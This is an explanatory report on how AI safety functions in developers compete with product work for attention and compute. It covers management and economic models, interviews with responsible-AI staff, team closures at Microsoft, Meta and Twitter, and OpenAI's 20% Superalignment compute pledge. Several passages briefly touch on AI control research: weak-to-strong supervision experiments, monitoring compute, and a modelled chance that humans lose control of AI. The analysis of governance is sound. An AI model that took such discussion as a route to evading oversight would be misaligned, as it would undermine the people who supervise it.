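# How safety work inside AI developers keeps, or loses, leadership attention, priority and money

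## How safety work loses attention, priority and money

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. They also employ people to find, measure or reduce the harm that the models could do. A team or activity with this purpose is a safety function. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Evaluation teams test models for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards, mostly before a release. Security staff stop outsiders from stealing a model and keep the model out of systems it shouldn't access. Monitoring teams watch what a model does once customers have it.

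The benefit of safety work is hard to see because it consists mostly of things that do not happen. A theft that security staff prevented does not appear in the accounts, while a new product can bring in revenue within weeks of launch. Yet safety functions and product teams draw on the same limited supply of attention, staff, money and computing power. Economists call it crowding out when one function loses these resources because another has a stronger claim on them.

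### What safety and product teams compete for

The most obvious resource that safety work shares with the rest of a company is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and test models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. The pool serves research, model development, paying customers and the company's own use. Safety work needs a good deal of compute because evaluators run a model many thousands of times, alignment researchers train experimental models, and monitoring often means running a second model over the traffic of the first. While chips are being used for this work, they are unavailable for serving customers or training the next model.

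Safety work also competes for senior engineers, because someone who can repair a failing training run can also build a good test of a model's behaviour, but cannot do both in the same week. Time before release is even scarcer, because evaluators cannot test the final model until it is nearly finished, when every extra week visibly delays the launch. Executives also have limited time to hear about any of this.

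More than a dozen AI professionals in Silicon Valley told CNBC for its 2025 article *AI research takes a backseat to profits* that development timelines were tightening and new products were taking priority over research and safety checks. Some were former employees and some spoke anonymously, so their account is better evidence of how the pressure felt than of how much work the companies dropped.

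### Attention, priority and financing

A safety function can lose this contest in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

Safety work loses leadership attention when executives and directors stop hearing about it or stop giving it time and space on their agendas. This can happen while its budget stays intact. For example, a company could fund an excellent evaluation team whose reports nobody senior reads.

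Loss of priority means that leaders know about a safety concern but rank it below something else when the two conflict. Every organisation ranks competing uses of its resources, openly or tacitly, and the ranking may become visible only when those uses conflict. CNBC reported that OpenAI released a model in April 2025 even though some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt "off". OpenAI later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

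A safety function loses financing when it doesn't receive money, people or compute, or receives them and later loses them. This can happen even when leaders praise the function often and rank it highly on paper. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to safety research is the best-known test of whether a stated priority leads to actual resources.

### How an issue reaches the people who decide

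Management research has a standard theory of attention, the first stage in this process. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) argues that a company's behaviour follows from how it channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention. It builds on Herbert Simon's point, made fifty years earlier, that people can weigh only a small part of what bears on a decision. Ocasio defines attention as noticing an issue, making sense of it, and spending time and effort on the issue and its possible answers.

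Ocasio argues that people act on the few issues and answers they have in mind, and that which ones they have in mind depends heavily on the situation. In field experiments he cites, visitors to parks and parking garages littered less when one piece of litter lay on the ground than when there was none, apparently because the lone piece reminded them of the norm against littering. A company's rules, roles, resources and relationships shape these situations for its staff by determining who attends which meetings and which papers they have in front of them.

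Ocasio calls these settings channels. They include formal and informal meetings, quarterly reports, customer surveys, budget requests and requests for capital. A meeting's location, length and agenda all affect which problems people think about. In a factory, for example, they will pay more attention to production problems. As a result, the same company can focus on long-term threats from its surroundings when it writes a strategic plan and on short-term cash when it approves investments. An AI developer could sincerely put safety at the centre of its strategy, then allocate chips each week in a meeting whose papers cover only customer demand and training schedules.

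What decides the ranking once several issues have arrived? Ocasio names four influences:

- the "rules of the game", meaning the mostly unwritten understanding of what earns status and reward;
- the players, above all the chief executive and the top managers;
- the positions people hold, since a head of sales and a head of security will read the same report differently;
- the resources a company already has, which bias it towards developing existing products and routines further.

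The last of these works against a young safety function almost automatically, because a product with paying customers already has staff, data and a place in the budget. The rules of the game are harder to observe from outside. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, emphasised these rules when he resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted by the commentator thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people need to look past specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. This is one departing employee's judgement, though his job was to communicate safety findings to a wider audience.

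The theory has become influential in research on company strategy (Joseph et al., 2024, *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm*). Ocasio called it preliminary and very general, and he counted it as a strength that it covers both companies that adapt and companies that fail to. That breadth also makes the theory hard to refute, because after any disaster someone can find a channel that failed to carry the warning. It is probably more useful as a list of things to check, such as who attends the meeting that allocates chips and whether anyone there represents the safety function.

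Narrow attention also has benefits. Ocasio stressed that concentrating on a few issues makes a company faster and more accurate at them. *The Attention-Based View of Great Strategies* (Ocasio and Joseph, 2018) argues that an organisation's ability to sustain attention to an idea matters more than where the idea came from. If this is right, a fixed slot on the agenda every month helps a safety function more than a stirring founding document does.

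### Why measurable work pulls effort away from the rest

When leaders hear a warning clearly and still choose to launch, incentives explain the decision better than inattention does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), provides the standard model of these incentives.

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drill what the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speech and writing, which the tests miss. Standard models of pay accounted only for the supporters' point. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that when a job has several parts, pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them.

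In the model, an employer wants several tasks done and can observe only a noisy measure of results, not effort. The employer pays a wage αx + β, where x is the measured result, α the commission rate and β a fixed sum. The worker dislikes risk and has one pool of attention, so more effort on one task makes further effort on the others harder. The worker will also do a certain amount of work without any incentive, and will divide that time between tasks as the employer asks. Much of what follows depends on this last assumption, which was unusual because most earlier models assumed that all work was unpleasant.

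For a job with one measurable task (task 1) and one that nobody can measure (task 2), the best commission rate in the general version of the model, if the worker does some of both, is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

In the numerator, B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, built from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of effort that leaves task 2 when task 1 gains one unit. So the employer should subtract the value of the displaced work from the value of the extra work. The denominator reflects the cost of making the worker bear risk, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measure of task 1 (σ₁²). If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. If the displaced work is worth as much as the extra work, the best bonus is zero, even with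 a perfect measure of task 1.

Their most surprising result is that weak incentives, which look like slack management, can be the best available. For example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and a job done with no care at all is worth nothing. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, every hour spent on care costs the builder money, so the builder puts all the hours into speed and delivers a worthless house on schedule. If the owner offers a flat fee instead, the builder does as much work as they are willing to do without a bonus and divides it as the owner wishes. The flat fee is better for the owner even if the builder does not mind risk at all.

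Holmstrom and Milgrom were not writing about AI, and their model fits AI developers only partly. Its assumption that tasks draw on a single pool suits compute better than human attention. Many safety researchers would clearly do some of the work without being paid for it. But the result concerns the person who divides the effort, and in an AI developer that is often a manager with a launch to deliver. It is much less certain that this manager would willingly look after the unmeasured task.

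An employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has several remedies. It can reward the neglected task, if a measure exists, or weaken the reward for the task that competes with it. It can restrict what people may do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom read the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. It can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives in the first don't harm the second. This last remedy is the theoretical case for a separate safety team. They warned that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work, since speed and quality often depend on the same person. A separate team can run the tests, but the whole company still shares one launch date. The split also creates a problem of the kind Ocasio described, because the team now has to get its findings from its own meetings to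 the one where chips are allocated.

### An invented example with 1,000 chips

An invented example shows how strong the pull toward product work can be. A firm has 1,000 chips. Giving x chips to product work produces a value of 40√x, and giving y chips to safety work produces a value of 20√y. Because of the square roots, each extra chip given to either kind of work adds less value than the one before.

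The firm gets the most value when the last chip in each use adds the same amount. The last product chip adds 20/√x and the last safety chip adds 10/√y. Setting these equal gives √x = 2√y, so x is four times y, and the best split is 800 chips for product and 200 for safety. Total value is about 1,414.

Now a manager makes the choice, and the bonus scheme credits the manager with all of the product value but only half of the safety value, perhaps because the other half comes from preventing accidents that nobody then sees. To the manager, safety is therefore worth 10√y. The same calculation gives √x = 4√y, so x = 16y, and the split becomes about 941 for product and 59 for safety.

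| | Product chips | Safety chips | Product value | Safety value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for safety | 800 | 200 | 1,131 | 283 | 1,414 |
| Half credit for safety | 941 | 59 | 1,227 | 153 | 1,381 |

Halving the credit given to safety work removes about 70% of the safety chips. The ratio of safety to product chips depends on the square of the credit, so a modest error in measuring the credit causes a large error in allocation. Total value drops by only 2.4%, and product value, which the firm can see, goes up, so nobody looking at the accounts would find anything wrong. The sign of trouble is that one more chip would now be worth twice as much in safety as in product work.

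The example also shows why weaker incentives can help. Suppose the firm cannot measure safety any better, so it halves the credit for product value too. The manager then compares 20√x with 10√y and returns to the split of 800 and 200 chips. Unequal credit caused the distortion, and low credit for both does no harm here because the number of chips is fixed. It might do harm in a real firm, where people may work less when the rewards shrink.

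### What the right share would be

An outsider who sees 59 safety chips out of 1,000 can't tell from that split alone whether product work has crowded out safety. The same 941 to 59 split would be correct in a different firm, where safety work really produces 10√y. To tell the two firms apart, the outsider would need to know what safety work is worth in each.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to work out what a regulator would choose for a real developer. In his model, one company divides its compute among research on stronger models (initially 50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top experts. It assumes a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI if nothing changes, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The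 table shows the model's results when extra safety compute comes entirely from the customers' share, at a constant rate.

| Safety share of compute | Customers' share | Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | none | 75% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 58% |
| about 31% | about 19% | 34.5% | 41% |
| about 46% | 4.3% | 69.1% | 31% |

In Gan's model, more safety compute always lowers the risk, but by less and less. The right share therefore depends on how much service the regulator will let customers lose, how much danger is assumed, and how productive safety research is. In the baseline, half of the safety learning at the starting split needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns from models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Gan presents these numbers as consequences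 of assumptions rather than as estimates.

His result on timing is more robust than any single percentage, though it may not hold if safety research becomes productive quickly enough as models improve. Knowledge gained early protects everything that comes after, so the best customer-funded plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and falls to the 5% floor by the halfway point in capability. This plan lowers the risk to 51% for the same loss of service as the constant 14.8%. A low safety share late in the period could therefore be part of a very good plan, and one week's figure is weak evidence of which plan a company is following.

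Published figures are hard to compare because they measure shares of different things. According to Gan, Anthropic reported that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, a figure that leaves out customers' compute. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which is a share of money and covers more than safety. In Gan's own starting split, safety has 5% of all compute but 9% of research compute.

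It is also unclear what counts as safety work. Some of it improves products, since a model that follows its developers' intentions more closely is easier to sell, and legitimate safety research can make a model more capable. That part of the work is easier to fund. In the chip example, if managers get credit only for the safety value that shows up in sales, the remaining 59 chips will tend to go to the research that sells. A company could then report a steady safety share while doing less work on rare and severe dangers.

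Changes in the resources given to safety work are usually better evidence of crowding out than the level of those resources. A safety team may lose chips or people while the danger it works on is growing, compute that leaders have approved may never arrive, or a company may bring a release date forward and cut the time for testing. Each of these is evidence of crowding out almost regardless of what share of resources safety work should ideally get.

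## Responsible-AI teams in large technology companies, 2019 to 2026

By 2019, years before chatbots became mass products, many large technology companies employed people to look for harm in their AI systems, work they called responsible AI or AI ethics. It mostly concerned products already in use, such as face-recognition software that made more errors on some racial groups than on others. AI developers now also run tests for dangerous abilities, which is different work, but the people doing it are in much the same position inside the company. In both cases, a small group with no product of its own asks colleagues with a launch date to do extra work. Researchers have interviewed many responsible-AI staff, who described the pressure they faced.

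### Three sets of interviews

Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people for *Owning Ethics* (2019), all at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most led teams and had some formal responsibility for ethics, while two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. The researchers also did fieldwork, including at meetings where these "ethics owners" compared notes. Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure after a run of public scandals was a main reason their jobs existed.

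Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 product managers, engineers, lawyers and others at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked on responsible AI individually rather than in a team, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues held 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

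Samples like these can't show how common a problem is. Most of the interviewees believe in the work and may overrate it, and people with strict confidentiality agreements stayed silent. The interviews are better evidence of how a warning gets lost, which the interviewees describe in very similar ways.

### Launch dates and missing numbers

Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that product managers, who control the time and money for a product, resisted recommendations likely to delay a launch. Few were hostile. Sam (a pseudonym), who had left a large company for a non-profit, described teams that were open to her suggestions but felt they had to get the product out. Timing contributed to the problem, because product teams often asked for advice after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive and the launch was close. Ethics workers had better experiences when teams consulted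 them while still working out the idea.

Senior leaders tended to stop supporting ethics teams when the teams got in the way of a launch. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for the ethics team in that situation.

Performance measures had a similar effect. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that companies reward staff for revenue, launches and clicks, and the ethics owners' meetings nearly always turned to how to include some measure of ethics in annual personnel reviews. Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees named the lack of suitable measures as one of their biggest problems. Those in product teams often had to restate their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, which might have little to do with what they had achieved.

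Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this problem when an employer can measure only one of two tasks. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James saw a severe case of it at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company kept promoting engagement by default, so only the people who wanted to slow the platform down had to prove their case.

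A numerical measure of ethics would not necessarily have solved this. When ethics workers gave engineers software for checking how a model treated different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Metcalf and colleagues worried that completing a checklist would create the impression that "ethics 'has been done'", and that people would then stop asking whether the product will hurt anyone.

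### Persuasion in place of authority

Ethics workers had no power to require changes, so they had to persuade people to make them. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Dave, who worked on user safety, found out who had influence in a team before he presented results to it. Ayesha, another doctoral student, described limiting her messages to engineers because she would need their goodwill again.

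These methods sometimes worked, but they distributed the work badly. Ethics workers spent more time with colleagues who cared and sometimes gave up on indifferent teams, so a product team that ignored them could end up with less scrutiny than one that was already careful. Siva, a director who oversaw a great deal of automation, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

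Reorganisations may do particular damage to work that depends on personal relationships. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned them, though the most detailed account is again from James, an intern who had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. One intern's account is thin evidence for a general claim, but the mechanism is plausible, because an ethics worker may have to find allies again after a reorganisation, while an engineer whose manager changes still has the product's code and targets.

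Relying on persuasion also put the risk on individuals. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Ali and colleagues found that workers from marginalised backgrounds felt this risk most.

### What later research confirms and corrects

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work, covering research up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often rank responsible AI below other AI development. In many, practitioners described having too few staff, product teams setting the timetable, and leaders resisting work that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies. Because 106 of the 161 studies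 used interviews, the count is better evidence of how widely practitioners share the complaint than of how much work companies drop.

The review also covers studies since 2023 that describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and internal review boards, whereas older accounts described lone volunteers. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards performance targets. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Responsible AI seems to have gained leadership attention and some staff, while its priority when it conflicts with a launch has changed much less.

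*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on one technology organisation, where researchers observed 11 governance and project meetings and four working sessions during 2023. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that the bigger obstacle was practitioners who resisted the process or felt it had nothing to do with them. Ali and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, had mostly described their coworkers as agreeable. These findings can both be true, since people can readily agree in a meeting and still resist spending an afternoon on a checklist. Other organisations may differ from the one observed.

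### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

In November 2022, just after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed its entire machine-learning ethics team, VentureBeat reported. The team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, was a co-author of Rakova and colleagues' study. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs, so the team had at least that many people. A week earlier, according to ForkLog, Chowdhury had said that the group had paused its work because of the takeover and had been clearly told not to "rock the boat". The dismissals were part of a layoff reportedly expected to affect about half of Twitter's staff, so general cuts under a new owner may explain them better than any view about how to organise safety work. Chowdhury also saw prejudice, saying in remarks republished by the Berkman Klein Center (2023) that people mistook the teams' scientific work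 for a liberal political agenda.

Microsoft's case is the best documented, because employees gave journalists a recording of an internal meeting. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In the recording, the vice president John Montgomery told the team that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would. He also said that the team was "evolving", with more of its effort moving into the product teams. Most of its members moved elsewhere in Microsoft. In March 2023 he told those who remained that the company was eliminating the team.

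Microsoft said that over six years it had added people responsible for its AI principles, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Former members replied that their job had been to explain those rules to product staff, who often read them and couldn't see how they applied. Microsoft could put a figure on the competing commercial incentive, having told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

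Meta closed two such teams. It disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, while it was cutting costs after its profits and share price fell (Fortune, 2022). In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta told Computing that it wanted to improve collaboration and bring the staff closer to "core product development". Its spokesman Jon Carvill said that the former team members would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company (IBTimes UK, *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*).

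Closing a team during a wave of layoffs doesn't prove that a company singled out its critics. VentureBeat reported that when Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, it also let go a 50-person research team that worked on machine-learning infrastructure. The Microsoft reorganisation is stronger evidence of crowding out, because the executive who carried it out cited the pressure to ship as his reason.

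There is much less research on how these companies organise the work now. After the 2023 closure Microsoft still had three groups working on the risks of AI, and it employs five of the 2026 review's nine authors, but a group that studies responsible AI may have no power to delay a product. Google's best-known dispute was in 2020. According to Platformer, the company fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru that year after she published a paper critical of large language models, and several leaders of her department left in the uproar that followed. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues list Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the developers that researchers still need to study. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to who at Microsoft or Google could delay a release in 2026.

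### Specialists in product teams or in a team of their own

Microsoft and Meta both defended their changes by saying that specialists do more good inside product teams. Some of the interview evidence supports them. Early advice worked better than late advice, and a specialist on the product team can give it early. Siva fairly pointed out that a small team could not audit every product at a large company. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also said that specialist roles inside product groups were one of the arrangements that helped.

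Critics object that a specialist in a product team usually answers to a manager with a launch to deliver, while a separate team at least has a boss whose success doesn't depend on the launch. At a workshop Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups went further and asked for a veto that nobody could overrule.

A separate responsible-AI team may still lack a veto, as Microsoft's did. The team could advise, but the company decided how much of the advice to take. In 2022 the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly. It proposed blocking artists' names and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns.

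The two arrangements can also coexist. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan, who studied corporate privacy and recommended having experts inside business units, a privacy professional who works across those units, and privacy on the board's agenda. Microsoft kept its rule-writers and product staff but removed the people who connected them.

To tell which view is right, a researcher would need to follow the specialists after a move. If the companies are right, product teams should hear about problems earlier and fix more of them, and the specialists should still be doing the same work a year later. If the critics are right, small fixes will continue, but objections to launching at all will become rare and the specialists will gradually move into ordinary product work. Fewer objections could mean either better products or staff keeping quiet about problems, so independent testers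 would also have to examine the products released under each arrangement, ideally at a company that moved its specialists one product line at a time.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Only two of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. Outsiders also can't easily count the launches a team prevented because, as Metcalf and colleagues noted, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to release. On the available evidence, placing specialists in product teams is probably a good way to fix routine problems early, but it is much less likely to stop a launch the product manager wants unless someone outside the team has the authority to delay it.

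## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to safety research

The responsible-AI teams mainly needed other people's time and goodwill. OpenAI's Superalignment team also needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI publicly promised it a specific share when it announced the team in July 2023. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. People who knew the team's work said it had by then received only a small part of the computing power it expected.

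### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which concerned superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. The company thought such systems could arrive within the decade. Developers make today's models behave partly by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI expected this method to fail once models did things people could no longer judge. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. It wanted to solve the main technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

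OpenAI worded the promise in two ways on the same page. In the summary, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it added that this would be "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It did not give a yearly schedule, say how the compute would be measured, or name a consequence for falling short.

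The promise looked generous at the time. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike, who wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one.

### Who allocated the chips

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI gave the team compute through its regular budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond their allocation. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that its regular budget never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that senior people routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati,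 the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

Despite the promise, the team still had to request chips through the ordinary procedure, from executives who also had to supply the rest of OpenAI's research. Like ethics workers at older technology companies, the team's leaders had to persuade people, and Kahn's sources thought only Sutskever had the standing to do it.

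Sutskever lost that standing in November 2023. As a member of the board of OpenAI's parent non-profit, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of the sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after this. One disagreed about the cause, saying the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team was short of chips all along and then lost the person who could argue for more.

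In December 2023 the team published research describing experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and mostly sympathetic to the team. They also had something to lose by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back a former employee's vested shares for criticising the company. (Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and would change the agreements.) A more serious gap is that Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests for compute, since refusals are ordinary in a company where everyone wants more. Its refusals to this team were unusual because OpenAI had publicly promised the team's work a large amount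 of compute and was refusing requests for far less.

### Leike's resignation and the company's answer

Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever, and made the complaint publicly under his own name. In posts on X quoted by CNN (2024), he wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Compute was one part of a longer disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities.

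Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep stepping up its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They stressed rigorous testing and evidence from real systems. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical methods for making much later models safe to testing the models OpenAI was then building. If he was right, part of the conflict was over which safety research should get the computing power. An executive who doubts a line of research has a legitimate reason to give it less, but OpenAI had publicly called this line critical to its mission less than a year earlier.

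In July 2024, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other US senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources", how it would do so, and, if it did not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman posted that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company, according to NDTV's article of the same title.

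Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before, but he left out the phrase "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger. He also widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety efforts in general, which made it easier to keep. OpenAI fairly pointed out that the 2023 text never gave the whole 20% to one team, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the text doesn't support counting all safety work, because it described OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT safer, and to prevent misuse and bias, as existing work that the new team would add to.

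The wider purpose matters because it lets a company count work it was already paying for. Suppose a company uses 12% of its compute on the safety of current products and promises 20% for "safety". It needs only another 8%, or possibly none if it relabels some product testing. This problem is called fungibility, and it also affects public budgets that reserve money for one purpose.

### Why the wording mattered

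An invented example shows how much depended on the phrase "secured to date". A developer has 100 units of compute a year when it makes its promise, and its capacity then triples every year. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year until a large final instalment. The table shows the results for these possibilities and for a promise of 20% of the developer's capacity at the time. Percentages in the table are shares of that year's total.

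| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's whole capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of current capacity | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

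A promise of 20 units in total is half of one percent of the compute the developer uses over the four years. A promise of 20% of its capacity at any given time is forty times as large. Many people understood OpenAI to be making the larger promise. A South China Morning Post headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's compute power without mentioning the date, and the senators also left it out.

The best-known figure in the case comes from a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, which took a year and a half and was published in April 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, the investigation reported that the Superalignment team got only around 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not specify whether this was a share of OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or of a later and larger total. If it was a share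 of the 2023 amount, the team received between a fifth and two-fifths of the 5% a year it would have had if the promised 20% were spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI's capacity had already tripled, about 1.7% of the new total would equal the full 5%.

Kahn's finding can be read the same way, because a team that received 5% in its first year would also have received nothing close to 20%. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI broke the literal promise. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver most of the compute in the final months.

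OpenAI's refusals of the team's requests for more chips are much better evidence of crowding out than the missing 20%. It could be reasonable to give most of the compute late, because OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards, and a new team of about 25 people can't make good use of a fifth of a large company's chips in its first month. But the team was already asking for more chips, so it evidently could have used some of them earlier. Gan's result on timing also favours an early start.

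### What an enforceable pledge would specify

A developer that wanted outsiders to be able to check its promise would have to settle at least six things:

- The base. The promise could be a fixed number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or a share of current capacity. It should also be clear whether the total includes chips that serve customers and chips the company has ordered but not yet received.
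- The period. OpenAI reset its compute budget every quarter, so a quarterly minimum would have suited it. A four-year total lets each quarter's managers leave the problem to their successors.
- The hardware. Suppose a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does four times the work of an old one. If it gives safety research 20 old chips, it has handed over 20% of its chips but only 8% of its computing power. A pledge could count the work that chips can do, or guarantee safety teams the same mix as other researchers.
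- Priority in the queue. Researchers submit jobs and wait for free chips. A safety team may have a large quota on paper and still get little done if a product team can always go first or interrupt a job that is already running.
- Who measures. The managers who compete for the chips shouldn't be the ones who count them. An internal auditor or an outside firm could check the usage records against a written definition of safety research, along with a figure for the work that existed before the pledge.
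- What follows a breach. For example, the company could have to repay the missing chip-hours in the next quarter before it starts another large training run, and report the shortfall to its board.

OpenAI's 2023 text only partly settled the first two and left out the other four. When the team didn't get its compute, it could ask the same executives again, and its leader could resign and complain publicly.

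Each of these terms has a drawback. A strict minimum wastes chips in any quarter when the researchers aren't ready to use them, although the company could let the researchers carry unused hours forward. A share of current capacity may grow beyond what the researchers can use. In the example above, it reaches 540 units in the fourth year, 27 times the first year's amount. Researchers can plan around a fixed quantity even if the company loses capacity. A sensible compromise might be a fixed minimum plus a modest share of any growth in capacity.

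Some safety spending grows as models are used more, even without a pledge. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. Spending on safety research doesn't grow automatically with the rest of the business, so it depends more on what the company has promised.

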